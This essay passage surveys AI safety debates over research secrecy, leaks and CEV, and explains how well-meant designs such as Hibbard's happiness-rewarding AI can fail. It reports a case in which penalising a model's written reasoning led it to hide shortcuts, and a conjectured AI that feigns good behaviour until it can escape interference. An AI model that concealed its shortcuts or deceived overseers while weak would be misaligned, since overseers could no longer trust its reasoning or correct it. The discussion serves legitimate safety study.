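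For most of the early debate, AI researchers published freely. AI developers still seemed to be becoming more open in 2017, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. Safety researchers disagreed about whether to welcome this. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, and thought people had good reason to fear that a few developers would get to create AGI and choose its values.

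### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may do harm or enable someone to do harm. It distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The nearest equivalent in AI is the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can turn into a working design without further help. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, because this shows an adversary with countless options which ones deserve a closer look. A warning that the first superintelligence will control the world carries this hazard because it may draw the attention of people who want that control.

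Trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large.

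Nuclear physics is the best-known precedent. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results. Secrecy across a whole field is, in Yudkowsky's terms, a unanimous strategy, and this effort largely ended when one physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie of France, refused to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. His paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilárd had probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little, because Germany fell far behind the United States for other reasons.

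### Results that make AI more capable

A project can keep its results secret without anyone else's agreement. The main reason to do so is to protect its lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that such a close race takes away two options the leader might need. One is to pause for safety work that can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished. The other is to accept worse performance in exchange for safety. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a project with a long lead can use it without being overtaken.

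Yudkowsky went further in a document he wrote in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would need. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of alignment, enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects, and two kinds of secrecy. "Research closure" is the ability to stop results leaving the project by default. "Opsec", short for operational security, is the ability to stop people stealing them. He graded each of them:

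| Level | Research closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff may keep a discovery to themselves, but colleagues are suspicious of those who do | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group works inside the project with its leaders' approval | The project encrypts its files, members of the closed group sign confidentiality agreements, and "your little brother" could not steal the work |
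| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | A major government could not steal the work unnoticed without unusual effort. The project screens its staff as a government would, and guards watch a server room with no outside connection |

His reasoning depends on a dangerous period, which he expected to last at least a year, when the project has an AGI but can't yet use it safely to stop other people from building one. The AGI could destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards and ran it at full power. If several governments obtained the code, he thought at least one would misjudge the danger and all of them would fear one another. He thought stolen ideas could be fatal too, guessing that somebody who had the main insights behind a safe design could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.

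He therefore wanted the leaders to accept that technical staff might have a way to erase the disks if the board decided to release the AI to the public. He also warned against mergers, because a tightly closed project that joins a looser one becomes a closed group inside a leaky organisation. Merging projects is the usual advice for ending a race, so secrecy and merging conflict as ways of making AI safer.

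The case against secrecy is mostly that it could concentrate power. OpenAI's founders hoped that spreading AI widely would stop any small group from monopolising it, and Elon Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely in general, but described a case where it does the opposite. In a closed field, each group has to make every discovery itself, which favours large groups. A small group has a better chance in an open field, where everyone shares their results and whoever adds the last idea wins. Suppose one group makes discoveries twice as fast as another, on average, and building an AGI takes ten discoveries. If neither group shares anything, the slower one finishes first about 6% of the time. If they share the first nine discoveries, it finishes first a third of the time. Openness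 helps the slower group in this way only if ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power is the bottleneck, the governments and companies that can pay for it keep their advantage.

Another hope was that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, partly because developers who share code tend to build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw.

How much a project loses by publishing also depends on timing. Bostrom noted that rivals would probably learn today's results before the final stage of a race anyway, so a project could publish early and stop later. But if a project can stop publishing when it chooses, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits.

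### Results that make AI safer

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much about other things. If a careless rival copies a safety technique, everyone is safer. Outsiders may also be more willing than a developer's own staff to work on safety, since its benefits go to everyone and the staff have other reasons to make the AI more capable. He added that the argument might reverse for an unusually altruistic project, because opening up would bring in people who cared less.

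Bostrom's condition is hard to apply because much safety research is dual-use. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) illustrates the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes a computer's answers more reliable without making the computer faster. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the development of programs that can. A project should publish as widely as possible any safety research that resembles interval arithmetic. It is much less clear whether to publish research that resembles probability theory, and it may take years to find out which of the two a new idea resembles.

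### A project's aims and progress

Bostrom thought that openness about aims was generally good. If rivals can see that they would share in a project's success, they have less reason to cut safety to beat it. In the 2013 race model, safety is the lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety of 0.5. If the leader publishes results that halve its lead, its safety falls to 0.25. If it instead convinces its rival that its aims are acceptable, and enmity falls to 0.4, its safety rises to 0.75. If it does both, its safety is about 0.38, which is worse than the 0.5 it would have under complete secrecy. This is a strong reason to decide separately what to say about aims and about methods.

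However, a declaration of good aims has to be believable, and it is less believable if the project keeps everything else secret. Yudkowsky wanted a project whose leaders were credibly committed to the common good, but only insiders can see how the leaders of a closed project behave.

Openness about progress has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and more accurate forecasts of danger could bring more money for safety work. It also lets a government see when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on the government. Rivals also learn how close the race is. That knowledge made teams less careful in some versions of the 2013 model, but it helped firms hold back in the later model of repeated competition.

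### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. The policy covered a research programme, begun in 2017, to find new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for good solutions. MIRI wanted foundations that would be easier to understand and align than the way companies train neural networks.

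Fear of helping other people build unsafe AI was only one reason for secrecy. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, also argued that explaining half-formed ideas took time and did outsiders little good. He compared such ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many of the facts of electromagnetism but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of notes. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced Faraday's findings to a few equations.

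He put more weight on how publication affected the researchers' own thinking. They knew that a deep idea about alignment might help somebody build a more powerful AI, so some shied away from such ideas until they had thought through the consequences. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported being able to think more freely. The new policy let them have an idea first and consider later whether to release it.

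MIRI expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. Recruits would be harder to find and judge, visitors would give less useful criticism, donors would have less information to base their decisions on, and researchers elsewhere would build less on MIRI's results. It still expected the policy to make research significantly faster overall. It also admitted that secrecy mattered less if AGI was close, since new theory would then have little time to influence work on making AI more capable.

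Two years later the programme had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Many at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff tried to rescue the work.

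The failure is weak evidence against the policy. MIRI had predicted faster progress and then gave up because progress was slow, but the same research might have gone more slowly in public, and nobody tried it both ways. MIRI did publish other work in 2020, including new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of the possibilities a reasoner considers is correct. But it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research, so comparing that work with the secret research would be little help in judging secrecy.

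Outsiders also can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. Other researchers should avoid the theory if it was wrong, but try it again if MIRI carried it out badly. Publishing the failed work would have helped them choose. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading, either. The research may have contained ideas that would have sped up AI, or it may have contained nothing useful, in which case MIRI suffered the drawbacks of secrecy and got no protection in return.

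MIRI did at least announce the failure, so it didn't use secrecy to hide bad news from donors. It later became more open about its strategy. When it released *Six Dimensions* several years after Yudkowsky wrote it, one of its staff explained that the institute had become less sure of the best path and thought more candid discussion across the field would improve the chances of a good outcome.

### Checking a claim of safety

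The main objection to a secret Friendly AI project is that nobody outside it could check whether its AI was safe. Developers get plenty of feedback about what their AI can do, because it either solves a problem or fails to, but much less about whether it will stay safe as it becomes more powerful. Bostrom inferred that a team can deceive itself more easily about safety than about ability, so outside criticism should improve safety work more than other work.

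Insiders also have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. He thought that openness, at least in peacetime, would even make a country stronger militarily. A project may be right that its work is too dangerous to publish, but it would give the same reason if the work were bad.

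Suppose a design has a flaw, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it. Five insiders will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7^5), and twenty reviewers will all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. These figures overstate the benefit of open review, because people trained in the same field make the same mistakes. If one flaw in ten rests on an assumption that every reviewer shares, five people miss 25% of flaws and twenty miss 10%. More reviewers of the same kind would hardly reduce that 10%. Someone who doesn't share the assumption might catch those flaws, but a closed project is less likely to include that person.

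In the 2025 argument over MIRI's old plan, Wei Dai used cryptography to show how much review a safety claim might need. A security proof in cryptography usually shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. The guarantee holds only if the problem really is that hard and attackers can do only what the proof assumes they can do. A proof might assume that attackers see only the encrypted messages, when in practice they can also measure how long a computer takes to decrypt them.

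Wei Dai pointed out that some widely used systems had turned out to be insecure years after their designers published proofs of their security. The whole field could read the proofs, and cryptographers look for mistakes because finding one makes a reputation. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting tampering, had a published proof from 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 the cryptographers Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found practical attacks on it. Cryptography is also much simpler and better understood than alignment. Wei Dai concluded that nobody could trust a small team working fast and in secret, even if it said it had checked everything three or four times.

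Another researcher replied that this proved too much. Cryptographers do build systems that are probably secure, although it takes a lot of care and the guarantees cover only certain kinds of attack. Many people wrongly trust their own designs, but an expert may still know that a system is secure in particular respects.

The reply is right about cryptography, where "secure" can have an exact definition. But experts know which definitions and assumptions to rely on largely because other people have spent decades breaking systems in public. Alignment has no comparable record, and nobody has an exact definition of Friendliness. A secret team might prove that its AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself, but the team would still have only its own judgement that those goals were right.

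Secrecy can also be partial. MIRI's policy allowed it to share results with other closed safety groups, and Bostrom wanted projects to let outsiders help with safety if they could do so without revealing too much. More recently, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends choosing among several levels of model release based on a risk assessment. Chosen reviewers are better than none, but there are fewer of them than there could be if the work were public, and a project may choose people who share its assumptions.

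### Whether secrets can be kept

Keeping research secret helps only if the secrets don't leak. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Officials said he aimed to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), alleges that staff found the device behind a television about two days after it was placed there. The engineer was not authorised to enter the room. Prosecutors also say that OpenAI's security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

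If the allegations are true, the company found the device quickly, but only after an employee had reached a room he wasn't supposed to enter. We can't tell from this case how many attempts go unnoticed. It also isn't the first accusation against an insider. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer accused of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly associated with Chinese AI companies.

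Both cases concern people who already worked inside the company, and a leak becomes more likely as more such people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking it. If 200 people know it for two years, the chance that it stays secret is 0.998^400, or 45%. If only 20 people know it, the chance is 92%. This is why Yudkowsky wanted people to learn only what they needed to know. But tighter secrecy makes the checking problem worse, because a small closed group has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

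Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that any major AI company could soon keep out a determined government, which is a harder opponent than a dishonest employee. Ideas also spread without theft, because researchers take what they know to new jobs and rivals learn from every new product what is possible. The leading companies now guard their most important methods, yet several of them still have models close to the most capable.

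Bostrom considered a country that leads in military technology but can never keep more than about one generation of it secret. If the country develops new generations faster, its rivals soon have them too, so its lead stays the same while everyone reaches the dangerous technology sooner. It would do better to advance as slowly as it can without losing its lead. The same reasoning applies equally to an AI company.

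## How well-meant designs can do harm

A project that kept its secrets, stayed ahead of its rivals and took every precaution it knew of could still build an AI that did terrible harm. In an early draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) roughly divides the mistakes that could lead to this into two kinds. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work the way its designers think it does. In a philosophical failure, it does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing.

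Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or some other favourite political system. The first communists were idealists who predicted that people would work shorter hours and be happier, and they were factually wrong. An AI can correct its makers' factual mistakes. A general AI built before Copernicus could still have worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. But an AI with a fixed instruction to implement communism couldn't use what it learned to reconsider the instruction.

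Yudkowsky described this as programming means instead of ends, and blamed it on a lack of technical knowledge. A programmer who fills a chess program with particular moves will produce one that plays no better than its author. A better method is to define winning and let the program search for moves. By the same reasoning, a designer might give an AI an end such as human happiness and let it find out which political system, if any, achieves it.

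### Training an AI to value happiness

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed something like this in a 2001 article, *Super-intelligent machines*. He wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Designers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat those predictions as values.

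Yudkowsky used this proposal as his example of a technical failure. He introduced it with a story, which may not be true, about a US Army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tested the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their own test hadn't exposed the mistake because the photographs they held back for it had the same flaw.

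He thought a machine for recognising happiness could go wrong in the same way, and the smile-seeking AI he later described to Karnofsky came from this idea. A superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces if its recogniser counted them as smiles.

*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard 2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it reward, with one primitive kind of neural network.

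The two men argued the point on public mailing lists that June. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that intelligence wouldn't help. He argued that an AI doesn't receive its code and check it against what the programmers meant, because the AI is the code. Even a neural network the size of a galaxy would have learned to detect clouds if the army had trained it on the same photographs.

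Yudkowsky developed this answer two years later in *Magical Categories*. An AI can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but to decide which of them shows a smile it needs a rule that the photographs don't contain. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else. If people label a million different images, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) rules still fit every label. Which of those rules the AI learns depends on how it generalises. Hibbard knew what he wanted the category for, so it was obvious to him that a molecular smiley face wasn't a smile.

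Some new cases also raise moral questions that never came up when people were labelling the old ones. An AI couldn't learn from labelled pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether it is killing to switch off the life support of a patient who has lost much of her brain. No ancient Greek was on life support, so that question didn't affect the labels.

Hibbard's best reply, in the same email exchange (*Re: Two draft papers*, 2006), was that people constantly rely on classifying things as others do. They disagree about borderline cases, but hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley face a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people about categories. Hibbard had already dropped the permanent, built-in recogniser in 2004. In his revised design, the AI kept relearning what humans and happiness were from people's agreement,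 and a separate part learned how to make people happy.

Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem. An AI that seeks agreement needs a rule for what counts as agreement, and it might mass-produce whatever that rule counted as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" A reader of *Magical Categories* added that such an AI might have a reason to deceive people. If it wants as many smiles as possible, it could make far more after taking over than it could get by pleasing its programmers. Its main reason to behave well while weak would then be to stop them from interfering.

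Hibbard was closer to the truth about what AI would understand, since current language models can explain why nobody wants a galaxy full of smiley faces. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether MIRI's leaders should think alignment is easier than they had expected, given how well GPT-4 followed directions and stayed within moral limits. Defenders of MIRI replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

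That reply fits what Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in 2013, but it fits *Magical Categories* less well. In 2008 he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Language models have made a good deal of progress on communication, and that should count as some progress on Friendly AI. However, a model's idea of "good" may work well in ordinary conversation and still contain mistakes. A superintelligence acting on that idea would search for whatever scored highest, which may be a strange case that the model has misjudged.

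### A penalty that hid what it punished

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a small technical failure. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google used the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

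The Gemini case is fairly similar to the tank story. In both, the training rewarded something that usually went along with what the developers wanted, rather than the thing itself. The Gemini case is worse in one respect, because the training also made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

This example is much weaker evidence for the fear that an AI will behave well until it is too powerful to stop. The model didn't need a plan to deceive anyone, since training makes whatever behavior scores well more common. Google could also measure how often the model took a shortcut without mentioning it, which a developer might not be able to do with an AI whose work people couldn't follow.

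### Hibbard's own correction

Hibbard later found a different fault in his proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. He said this made the argument about smiley faces moot. Yudkowsky had similarly warned in his draft that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewrite their brains.

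This fault is more serious than the smiley-face one, because a better recogniser wouldn't fix it. The AI could identify every human correctly and measure their satisfaction perfectly, and the humans really would be satisfied. The designers' mistake is to want satisfaction no matter how the AI produces it, so the failure is at least partly philosophical.

Hibbard replaced the happiness proposal with a new design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that people can't adequately describe their values in rules, so an AI should learn them statistically. To keep the AI from changing people to suit itself, he had it judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. For example, if it judges the next century by the values people hold today, it gains nothing by altering the people who live then. By 2014 Hibbard listed MIRI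 as one of his two affiliations. He had also come to doubt that anyone could easily prove an AI ethical, and suggested estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

Judging the future by today's values could preserve today's moral mistakes. The same approach in 1800 would have preserved slavery wherever most people approved of it. Hibbard discussed AI that adapts as humanity's values change, but such an AI has to distinguish a genuine change of mind from one it has caused.

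### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already proposed a way to avoid fixing values in advance. It suggested that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The superintelligence should then act where people's wishes would agree. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

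Yudkowsky explained his sense of "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision, but his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to be free of it. If Fred became the person he wants to be, he would be horrified by the plan, so helping him doesn't include killing Steve.

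Yudkowsky used three measures to judge how far to trust such an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have, though it may be a poor reason to fill their lives with it.

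CEV was meant only as a starting point. The AI would work out what humanity wanted it to become, and could then replace CEV with a different procedure or shut itself down. Yudkowsky contrasted this with proposals to program an AI with a few great moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so even if designers conveyed ten of them correctly, the AI would ignore all the others. A few more principles wouldn't help much, because if the designers had chosen badly, they would still have no way to correct the mistake.

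At best, this protects against philosophical failure, which means choosing the wrong goal for the AI. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to build an AI that could hold any safe goal at all without wiping out humanity, and he warned that debating what the goal should be was a fun distraction.

### Whose volition counts

Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, without giving the programmers' wishes extra weight. He defended this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are able to build a superintelligence and afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they would have to advise him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in his extrapolation. The American would give them the same advice, so each side has a reason to follow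 it.

If rival projects believed a leader would do this, they would have less reason to cut safety to beat it. But they could easily doubt a definition that will take years of technical work.

An AI that takes everyone's wishes into account still needs a rule for weighting them. Yudkowsky said that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would win whenever its preference was more than six times as strong. There is no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and multiplying this way could favour fanatics unless extrapolation makes them less fanatical.

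Another problem is deciding whose wishes the AI should count. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Until they did, a chimpanzee's interests would count only as far as people cared about them. He also worried about giving each person a separate AI that followed their own volition. An infant has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might turn it into something other than a human adult. A collective process could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but he thought separate processes would have no way to return to a collective one. He admitted that the collective choice risked a tyranny of the majority, which he was willing to accept as better than being dead.

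### What happens if volitions do not converge

People might still disagree even if they knew more. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait where humanity's wishes are unpredictable. If those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wanted a young Friendly AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

An AI that gets no answer from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) may fail safely, but it doesn't protect the world from the next AI. A project that used up its lead on CEV and got no answer would be back in the race with less time. Partial agreement might be enough to help. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips, even if they agreed about little else. An AI that acted only on that wish could still be very useful if it stopped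 others from building unfriendly AI.

*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the further people's values are extrapolated, the harder it is to find agreement. People agree more on practical matters in the present than on distant ideals, and becoming "the people we wished we were" depends on the ideals. If two people's extrapolated values depend on twenty independent open moral questions, and they have a 95% chance of agreeing on each, they have only a 36% chance of agreeing on all twenty. The paper suggests combining everyone's wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. This would make agreement easier, but people would be compromising before they had learned the relevant facts.

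Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this two days after writing it. He worried that his rules about how much agreement the AI needed would make the programmers' first choices too hard to change, so he wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the whole process. That makes a bad beginning easier to repair, but it also makes it easier for a faulty extrapolation to remove the rules that limit the damage.

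### Whether the extrapolation can go wrong

The AI needs some definition of volition before it can ask people which definition they would prefer. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind which one people ended up with, as long as it was a nice place to live. But the programmers would then have made a permanent choice for everyone, which they had set out to avoid.

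It may also be unclear whose wishes the AI ends up following. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a modern computer scientist, who wants to solve a puzzle about patterns on a randomised grid. If enough learning turns the hunter's wishes into the scientist's, an AI that acts on those new wishes may have replaced the hunter's values while claiming to improve them.

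Philosophy could change people's values even more. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave people many of their moral beliefs because the beliefs helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these arguments support drastic changes to human values. They propose using the arguments to test approaches to alignment, since an approach that can't cope with them is incomplete. Extrapolated humans might, for example, accept such an argument and stop caring more about their own children than about strangers. People would disagree about whether that was moral progress or a malfunction.

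Asking people to look at the result might not show whether it is good. Yudkowsky thought a good future was certain to horrify us in some way. Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would have to distinguish a future that is merely shocking from one that has gone wrong.

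Arbital later described CEV as something to try only if a project was extremely confident that it could align an AI on complicated targets. Yudkowsky came to prefer a limited task AI for the first attempt, partly because an AI with a detailed grasp of human values could do more harm than one with none.

### Near misses

A near miss is a design that gets most of human values right but one part wrong, with results that may be worse than extinction. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes an AI with flawed friendliness from one that is plainly unaligned.

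An AI meant to keep people alive could cause more suffering than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. The paperclip AI would kill people for their atoms, which would end their suffering. The other would keep people alive, perhaps in enormous numbers for billions of years. If it had the wrong idea of how they should live, they could suffer for all that time, and it would be too powerful for them to escape.

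*With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, describes a mild form of this harm: robots protect people from every danger and distress and leave them no freedom. A cruder possibility is an AI that serves its owners perfectly and helps them keep everyone else in servitude. That would be a near miss only if the owners did not intend it.

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought such near misses were unlikely. He argued that anyone careless enough to choose foolish values for an AI would probably make technical mistakes too, and "mostly, they're just gonna kill ya". A near miss would require the builder to solve the deep technical problems and then fail at the easier task of choosing a goal. This argument was reasonable for hand-built AI, but it is less convincing for systems that learn from human writing, because they pick up many human concepts without their builders having solved those problems.

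Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, argued in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018) that getting alignment almost right could cause far more suffering than failing completely. If so, somebody who improves a very bad design may make the future worse by their own standards, because the improved design is close enough to human values to involve humans but not close enough to treat them well.

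MIRI had taken the possibility seriously before then. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser wondered how "worse-than-paperclipping" AIs are distributed around Friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and how much extra work a team that could build an AGI would need to do to get past them. He expected to find out only by trying to build the systems, and he gave this as a reason for doing technical research.

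### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (edited by Yudkowsky, 2017) uses "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. Suppose an AI contains an exact description of human values, *V*, and tries to maximise *V*. A single error that reverses the sign would make it maximise −*V*, which means creating the worst world humans can conceive of. An AI that only maximises paperclips contains no description of human values for an error to reverse.

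A well-meant design can also lead to harm through extortion. Someone who wants to control an AI will look for the most effective threat against it. If the AI is pursuing *V*, that threat is to create the world that is worst for people, so the extorter has a reason to prepare to do so.

One possible repair is to add a decoy to the AI's goals, so that it treats some harmless event as the worst thing that could happen, such as someone writing a particular meaningless number on a piece of paper. An AI with a reversed sign would then fill the universe with paper bearing that number, and extorters would threaten to write it. But an AI able to rewrite itself would notice that nobody had any reason to write the number except that its own goals mentioned it, so the easiest way to prevent the event would be to delete the decoy. The decoy might last longer if it were an event that would occasionally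 happen anyway, but it would need a small enough weight to keep the AI from spending all its effort on preventing that event.

Arbital's preferred solution is to leave the full description of human values out of an early AI. A limited task AI could avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved. People training it could also label both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad", so that an AI with its goals reversed couldn't rank one as worse than the other. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, and designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, so designers may be able to keep well away from them.

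A reader pointed out that an AI built with this precaution, if forced to choose between everyone's death and something worse, wouldn't care which happened. Another doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, since valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. Both objections are strong, and the second applies to nearly every current training method. For example, a model that learns from human ratings learns what people rate lowest as well as what they rate highest.

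OpenAI discovered this by accident in 2019. Its researchers were training a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages in ways that people liked. People compared samples, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and GPT-2 received a score based on the predictions. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from ordinary language. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the score. By itself, that would have turned the penalty into a reward for drifting and produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so drifting was still penalised and the text stayed fluent.

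Training now pushed GPT-2 toward the fluent text that people would rate worst. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

Nobody was hurt, and the researchers could fix the bug and start again. The case shows that an ordinary coding mistake can turn a detailed record of human preferences into a guide to what people most dislike. It doesn't show that a reversed sign would go unnoticed throughout a superintelligence's development, since such an error would usually be obvious while the system was still weak.

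### Weighing a near miss against success

Suppose extinction has a value of 0, success 1, and a near miss −10. A project with a 10% chance of success, a 1% chance of a near miss, and an 89% chance of extinction then has an expected value of 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) + 0.89 × 0 = 0. With these values, the small chance of a near miss cancels the whole benefit of the project.

More generally, if a near miss is *D* times as bad as success is good, a project with a chance *p* of success breaks even when its chance of a near miss is *p*/*D*. So everything depends on *D*:

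| Value of a near miss | Chance of a near miss that cancels a 10% chance of success |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10% |
| −10 | 1% |
| −100 | 0.1% |
| −1,000 | 0.01% |

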